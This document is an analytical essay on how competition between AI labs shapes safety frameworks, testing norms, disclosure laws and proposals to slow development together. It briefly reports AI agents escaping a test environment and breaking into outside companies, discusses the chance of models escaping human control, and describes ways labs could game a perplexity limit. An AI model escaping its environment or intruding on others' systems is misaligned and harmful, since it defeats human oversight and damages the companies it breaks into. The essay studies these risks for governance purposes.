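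If employers' commercial interests shaped beliefs, people in industry should think differently from academics. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts and found two clusters of belief, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks averaged 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among AI safety researchers. Safety researchers differed far more from the other two groups than those groups did from each other, which fits sorting by belief or training better than a divide between companies and universities. But 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The sample included only about 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers, and the published comparison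 does not separate rival labs.

Another divide is between researchers who study AI safety, including the risk of extinction, and those who study AI ethics, including bias and other present harms. Some critics of the March letter thought that talk of an apocalypse distracted from those harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, although 51% of authors with at least two papers had touched on both subjects. The collaboration figure pools the years 2020 to 2025, so it cannot show whether the gap widened after ChatGPT. They attribute the gap to differences in method, history and moral priority, and did not test whether competition contributed to it.

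Experts regard competition as a serious danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated the severity of risks they knew about. The 68 with expertise in "competitive dynamics", a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, gave it an average 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years. Their average estimate fell to about 7% when they assumed pragmatic countermeasures.

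The 95% confidence interval around that average (12.0% to 21.6%) implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 20 percentage points. Saeri and colleagues report that, for AI risks in general, experts still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe after three rounds of reading each other's reasons. A single study cannot show that this wide spread had grown, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may worry more than most. The experts also judged whether a race makes unsafe releases more likely, not whether it makes opinions more extreme.

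### Companies that changed their positions

No known study isolates the effect of competition on polarisation. The closest evidence comes from companies whose stance changed along with their market position, and those changes went in both directions.

Meta promoted open weights in 2023, when OpenAI and Google were ahead. In late 2025 it turned to a closed model, Spark, to compete with the leaders, according to Egypt Independent. By April 2026 it planned to open some models and keep some of the largest private, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called a hedge. In August, after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, Meta released a family of small open models and said it would open the weights of its most advanced model. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that the company was trying to regain momentum and set itself apart. These changes are consistent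 with a lab using openness to stand out when it is behind.

Competition moved OpenAI back towards a more moderate position on openness. In early 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's open models, Altman said OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about sharing how its technology works (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). In July 2026 OpenAI joined more than 200 companies in signing a letter supporting open weights. Sutskever had expected opinion to turn against openness by then.

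Intermediate positions also survived among people who advise on policy. *AI Model Registries* (2024) finds no consensus on whether open models need heavier or lighter regulation than closed ones. But the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that open models should be judged by the risk they add beyond what closed models and other technologies already make possible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the size of this added risk unclear and urges researchers to accept evidence pointing either way. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) starts from the benefits of openness and treats it as a matter of degree, since a developer can share weights without sharing its data or training code.

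Anthropic did not sign the July 2026 letter on open weights. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), the company replied by warning of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments with powerful models, but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights. The next day, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among 1,324 employees of competing AI companies who signed a joint statement on pacing AI development.

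## Whether voluntary norms on publication and testing can hold

OpenAI was following its own rules when it spent six months preparing GPT-4, and so was Google when it took three weeks to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many developers have written such rules into safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company tests for and the safeguards it will then apply. But a company can rewrite its own framework. A voluntary norm lasts only if a company would lose more than it gained by breaking it, or if each company expects the others to keep it.

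### Competitor clauses

Some companies have announced in advance when they might relax their safeguards. By October 2025, 13 organizations had published safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found a competitor clause in at least six of these frameworks, though some only implied it.

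| Company | Date of clause | What the company may take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Another developer has passed, or will soon pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections |
| Meta | February 2025 | A catastrophe could happen without Meta's particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Existing tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help |
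| Amazon | February 2025 | Public research or existing tools already give similar help |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Another developer has a highly capable model without comparable safeguards |

*Summarized from Williams and colleagues.*

Anthropic's clause had already grown broader. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a rival's lapse meant that Anthropic itself added little to the danger, as long as it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. OpenAI set stricter conditions. It would have to confirm the rival's lapse rigorously, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

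These clauses rely on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. In a hypothetical example, three labs each receive 1,000 requests for dangerous help and block 95% of them, so 150 succeed in total. Lab C then releases a model that blocks only 60%, which raises the total to 500. In response, Lab B lowers its rate to 70% and Lab A to 75%. Both still block more than Lab C, but the total rises to 950. Their changes together added 450 successful requests, compared with 350 from Lab C's release.

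The result is different if dangerous users look for the least protected model and all move to Lab C when it relaxes its safeguards. Then 1,200 of their 3,000 requests succeed whatever Labs A and B do, so those labs protect nobody by keeping their stricter safeguards. This is the companies' argument for the clauses.

Williams and colleagues doubt that users switch so easily. A criminal may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, may find an open model hard to run, or may get more help by combining two models. People don't seek out a chatbot that gives harmful health advice, so such accidents increase with the number of people using poorly protected models. The risk of losing control of an AI system can also add up across models. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2%.

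A lab must also judge its rivals correctly, which is difficult because developers keep some safeguards secret and sometimes cannot classify even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections as a precaution because it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A lab under pressure can more easily persuade itself that its rivals are careless when they publish less.

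Safeguards could also weaken through a series of small changes. If each of the six companies made one change that raised the total risk by 5%, together they would raise it by about a third. Williams and colleagues analyse what the clauses permit and report no case of a company using one, so this remains a prediction.

Competitor clauses let a careful lab lower its standards if a rival does so first. This reduces the careful lab's losses but not what the rival gains by going first.

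### Anthropic's revised commitment to delay

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In the May 2025 version, it still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could be catastrophic unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025).

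Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

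Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could greatly accelerate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

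Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies when a close competitor is careless, which is when race models predict the most pressure to cut back on safety. It is also unclear whether either applies when Anthropic cannot tell how careful its competitors are. Two labs with the same policy could both go ahead even though each was willing to wait, because neither had strong evidence about the other. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists the appendix on competitors.

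Anthropic's new policy is unusually direct evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, because the company itself gives competition as a reason. But Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it was responding to a race it expected. In announcing the policy, Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of its planned protections might also be impossible for a single company to achieve, and it cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

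Critics and defenders also disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant argued that earlier statements about delaying "if needed" would make little sense if Anthropic had meant to delay only when others did. Another pointed to escape clauses and to Anthropic's hope that its policy would lead to regulation. The 2024 competitor clause supports the second reading for later versions, since readers could have known that the promise had an exception. Even so, Anthropic went from a general commitment with an exception to commitments that apply only in particular competitive situations.

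The defence of this change is that a careful company does more good at the front of the race than by stopping. That may be true of a company that uses its position to develop safeguards others adopt. But a company at the front also pushes its rivals to hurry, as OpenAI's forecasters expected GPT-4 to do. Every lab can also regard itself as the careful one, so all of them could use the same argument to continue.

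Anthropic added disclosure requirements when it loosened its commitment to delay. It now promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals pose similar risks, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs. In that case, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. For the most capable models, outside reviewers must publish their own assessment if Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. These rules make a poorly supported decision more embarrassing, but they don't reduce the business Anthropic would lose by waiting.

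### Changes that companies do not announce

Readers can hold a company to its framework only if they know when the framework changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public safety frameworks of 12 developers and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, what triggered the duty or how strong the duty was. For the eight pairs that came with a changelog or announcement, Zhu checked whether someone who read only that text would learn of each change and its direction.

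The companies' accounts failed this test for 64% of 392 material changes. For about half of these, the account did mention the general type of commitment that had changed, but for the rest, 30% of all 392 changes, it did not.

Three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share to just under half. Companies described the changes that strengthened commitments more clearly than those that weakened them. Of the weakened commitments, 70% failed Zhu's test, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

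Some of the changes directly affected testing. OpenAI had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access", but its next version kept only an optional provision on outside evaluation. The 12-item changelog did not mention this. DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from its example of how much a model would have to accelerate AI research to cross a threshold, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

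Anthropic's version 3.0 made 86 material changes, more than any other revision Zhu traced. Of these, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 added one. Anthropic usually publishes a redline, a copy with every edit marked, but lists none for version 3.0. It explained at length why it had loosened its main commitment, but its account failed Zhu's test for 58 of the changes.

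A weaker rule does not always mean worse tests. In 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between comprehensive assessments from three months of improvements to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. Zhu's method also leaves room for error. Language models did much of the coding, Zhu decided the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models' classifications often differed on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, although the overall pattern held when different models did the coding.

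Zhu did not test whether competition caused the weakening, and warns against assuming that a change left out of a changelog was deliberately hidden. The people who write a changelog may concentrate on the new measures they are proud of. Whatever the reason, a company risks less damage to its reputation by weakening a promise when it expects few readers to notice.

### Claude's delay and the OpenAI board dispute

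Anthropic's best-known act of restraint was holding back the first version of its chatbot Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. It used the model for safety research instead of releasing it. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement from March 2023, Anthropic said that it generally did not publish research on improving AI capabilities, because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it was also cautious about demonstrating them. It said it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the models already available had narrowed. Claude came out on 14 March, the same day as GPT-4.

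In *Decoding Intentions*, which Georgetown's CSET published in October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner interpreted this delay by Anthropic as a costly signal. Such signals are statements or actions that cause the sender a loss, either immediately or if it breaks its word. Rivals learn little from a promise that carries no such loss, because a careless company can make the same one. Anthropic had given up possible revenue and an early lead, which made its stated concern for safety more believable. They wrote that it had shown its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. They also saw GPT-4's system card as a signal of caution, but thought OpenAI's more conspicuous actions had drowned it out.

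Toner was also on OpenAI's board. According to *The New York Times*, Sam Altman, the chief executive, complained to her that the paper criticized OpenAI's safety work while praising a competitor's. He told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded her, and that such criticism was dangerous while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. Senior OpenAI figures, including Ilya Sutskever, discussed whether she should leave the board. Toner later said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to remove her.

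On 17 November 2023, the board, including Toner and Sutskever, dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to review the events, later attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The paper therefore contributed to a dispute over trust rather than a vote against racing.

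Altman's complaint suggests that an unfavourable comparison with a rival mattered to OpenAI. But he was objecting to the criticism, so the complaint does not show that the comparison led the company to test more. The employees' letter also casts some doubt on the idea that staff will make a company more careful, because most employees backed the chief executive against a board that had the legal power to restrain him. However, they had been given little explanation for his dismissal, and many stood to gain from a planned share sale, so the letter is weak evidence of their views on safety.

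The delay did not prevent a race. OpenAI, which had made no similar promise, released ChatGPT later in 2022, and Google declared its code red within weeks. If Anthropic had released a popular chatbot that summer, the race might have begun a few months earlier, but nobody can know whether Claude would have had the same effect. The delay could also influence only rivals who knew about it, and few people did. Imbrie and his co-authors noted that Anthropic had explained it in the middle of a long document, where it went largely unnoticed.

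The delay also did not become a lasting rule. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an online critique of that model's release, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, the impression of a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch," though it adds that this was never a firm public commitment. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised benchmark scores above GPT-4's. The early delay is good evidence that a company can give up an advantage, at least before it depends heavily on sales, but it gives little reason to think that one company's restraint will lead others to do the same.

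### Imitating a careful rival

Companies sometimes copy each other's safety policies. Anthropic says it hoped its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", and that OpenAI and DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and DeepMind published its first in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. Some companies also adopted filters similar to the ones Anthropic had developed against requests for help with biological weapons.

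Anthropic's example probably helped, but governments were pressing for the same thing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Publishing a policy also costs much less than delaying a product. The filters are better evidence of a race to the top, because a company has to build and run them, and they sometimes block legitimate users.

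Williams and colleagues suggest that higher standards can benefit a company in several ways. A company known for safety may attract customers, business partners and skilled staff. It may have more influence over new regulations if it already meets them, and a good record may protect its reputation after an accident. A company that drops a safeguard it once considered necessary may also face greater legal liability, because it can no longer say that the danger was unforeseeable.

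With these benefits, a lab gains more from being careful, even if its rivals are not. But a good reputation with customers, like the market incentives in Tsoy's model, does little to encourage tests that customers cannot see. Staff can see more, and Anthropic promises to show most employees its full risk reports. However, an employee who leaves a lab over its standards needs a more careful employer to join, and DeepMind's departing researchers mostly went to other commercial labs.

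### What the law requires

Disclosure laws make it harder for a company to save money or time by withholding information. The table compares three American state laws with the European Union's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act.

| Rules | Start date | Main disclosures | Minimum length of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework; risk summary with each new model; serious incidents within 15 days | None |
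| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety framework; serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's, with independent audits every year from 2028 | None known |
| EU code of practice | August 2025 | Framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office; summaries for the public where necessary | 20 business days as a guide |

California's law places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. Such a company must have a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, what safeguards it uses and how it involves outside evaluators. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new model. OpenAI released GPT-4o three months before publishing its system card, and a delay like that would be unlawful for a model the law covers. The law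 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or whether a company is following its framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Companies may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

SB 53 does not specify how many tests a company must run, how long it must spend on them or what result should stop a release. A developer that promised a week of testing and completed it would have kept its promise. This could encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because a regulator can more easily prove a breach of a precise commitment.

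New York's law has similar aims. Its fines also reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers, and it was the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could catch a company that had skipped tests it promised to run. But if they judge each company only by its own framework, a company with low standards will find the audit easier to pass.

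The EU's code comes closest to setting a minimum. It treats four weeks as appropriate for most evaluations and asks developers to try as hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. A company can decline to sign the code and show in another way that it complies with the AI Act, which requires testing of the most capable models but does not set a number of days. The public also sees less than the AI Office does.

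California and the EU also have rules on revising frameworks. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Signatories of the EU code must review their frameworks at least once a year, keep a changelog and send updates to the AI Office within five business days. Zhu points out that a company can meet these duties with a general explanation that leaves out individual changes. Companies failed to clearly announce 60% of the changes in three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in five revisions afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but there is no sign of improvement yet. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction.

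The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws also think more work remains. In September 2026, after reports of AI agents breaking into real companies' systems, they called the incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

A disclosure law that applies to all large competitors removes the advantage a company gets by publishing less than its rivals. It may also deter companies from promising tests and then dropping them. But until a law sets minimum testing requirements, a company can still gain time on its rivals by promising little testing.

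### Proposals to slow down together

Amodei, Pachocki and other employees of competing AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a joint statement published on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They called for an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of AI development once AI systems do much of the work. They did not ask for an immediate stop or pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

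A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying afterwards, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". The two-lab example without a penalty is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by cutting testing whatever the other does.

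Employees gave up little by signing the statement, and it bound no company. Its main effect is on what labs believe about each other. If staff and executives at rival companies publicly say they would accept a slowdown, each lab has more reason to think the others might keep an agreement. That helps if labs would be careful when their rivals were, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each lab gains by breaking the agreement even if the others keep it.

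That November, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed more specifically that developers adopt "common limits" on their models and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that careful labs need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and said that OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

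Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Engineers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and later train it to follow instructions. To measure perplexity, they record the probability the model gave to each token that came next in a test document. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so a better predictor has a lower score. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.70 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 50%.

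Pachocki published the log-perplexity scores of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a private set of the company's own code. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expected models to gain further transformative abilities at scores of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, calculated that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take a lab about 11 months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one. An outside evaluation of the length the EU's code of practice suggests would take up four of those weeks.

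### Objections to the yardstick

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own trend, but saw drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes two of Anthropic's concerns. A perplexity limit would give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own problems with keeping models aligned with human intentions. Labs could also use the time gained to find better ways to train models.

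A limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would not have distinguished OpenAI's GPT-4o from its more capable o3. Lorica noted that the two models had roughly the same perplexity, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capabilities and GPT-4o only 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capabilities rose about 52% as fast as they did among the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the most advanced closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov was unsure of, a strict cap would at most halve the speed of progress. A cap would also give labs a new reason to improve the other stages of training, so progress under it could be faster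 than the past rate suggests.

Labs could evade the limit, too. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagined a lab training a model never to use the letter "Z". The model could be extremely capable but appear to be under the limit because it would score badly on ordinary text. They still thought a perplexity limit would be better than nothing and could be part of a broader set of rules. It is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, because it involves a number.

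Log-perplexity per token is difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models each have a total log-perplexity of 91 on the same passage. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 169, their scores per token are 0.70 and 0.54, even though they predict the passage equally well. Measuring the score per character would solve this problem, but the labs would still need a common test document that none of them had used in training.

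Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in which measure is chosen, since a limit on the score per token would restrict Anthropic sooner than OpenAI. But Pachocki had acknowledged that the scores were hard to compare and did not reflect advances made after the first stage of training, and analysts outside both companies raised similar objections. These are good reasons to combine perplexity with other measures, as Pachocki had proposed from the start.

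The exchange may matter more for publication than for the proposed limit. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's scores gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). That makes the disclosure a more credible signal than one that gave rivals nothing useful. Anthropic responded with its own figures within about two weeks, even though both companies usually guard information about training. The scores were much easier to share than a training method would have been, but a norm needs this kind of reciprocal disclosure to spread.

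### Competition law, verification and foreign rivals

Labs that agree to slow down risk breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and an agreement to delay products could qualify. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the claim that competition itself was dangerous.

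Competition law can also protect against agreements that weaken safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could likewise use talks about common standards to settle on weak ones.

The legal risk depends on what labs do together. American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did. Sharing test methods is also easier to defend than agreeing on release dates. Kaplan described Pachocki's proposal as one that labs could adopt individually, which is safer than a contract between them, though a court might still infer an agreement from matching promises. A limit set by law would largely avoid this risk. Clearer legal permission would make cooperation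 less risky, but a lab could still gain as much by secretly breaking its word.

The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that a slowdown has to be collective, and that companies and countries would need a way to check that everyone was keeping to it. An inspector could run an agreed test on a model that a lab hands over, but it is much harder to show that the lab has no better, undeclared model, especially if it uses that model only for its own research. Inspectors might need records of how the lab used its computers, and employees who report violations might need protection. Labs would resist giving access that could expose their methods, so the inspectors would have to be independent and bound to secrecy.

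Verification gives a lab less to gain from cheating if it expects to be caught, and less reason to cheat first if it can see its rivals keeping their word. Verification works only if labs that are caught face consequences, and neither the July statement nor OpenAI's proposal includes a penalty.

Foreign developers are the hardest case for all of these approaches. A state law may reach a Chinese company that does business in the state, but the state's regulators cannot easily inspect its laboratories. Customers and employees in the United States have little influence over it. If the company publishes a model's weights, people anywhere can run the model and remove its safeguards. American companies could then cite that model under their competitor clauses. Microsoft's framework mentions open-weight models, and Williams and colleagues note that the EU's code seems to allow such comparisons when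 a company decides how securely to protect its own weights.

Some restraint still makes sense when a lab has a foreign rival. A company with a six-month lead can spend an extra month on testing and stay ahead, and Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead relies on the same reasoning. When several labs are only weeks apart, none has enough of a lead to do this. An agreement between governments could cover foreign labs as well, but each government would also weigh military and economic advantage, and no AI company's safety framework can change that.
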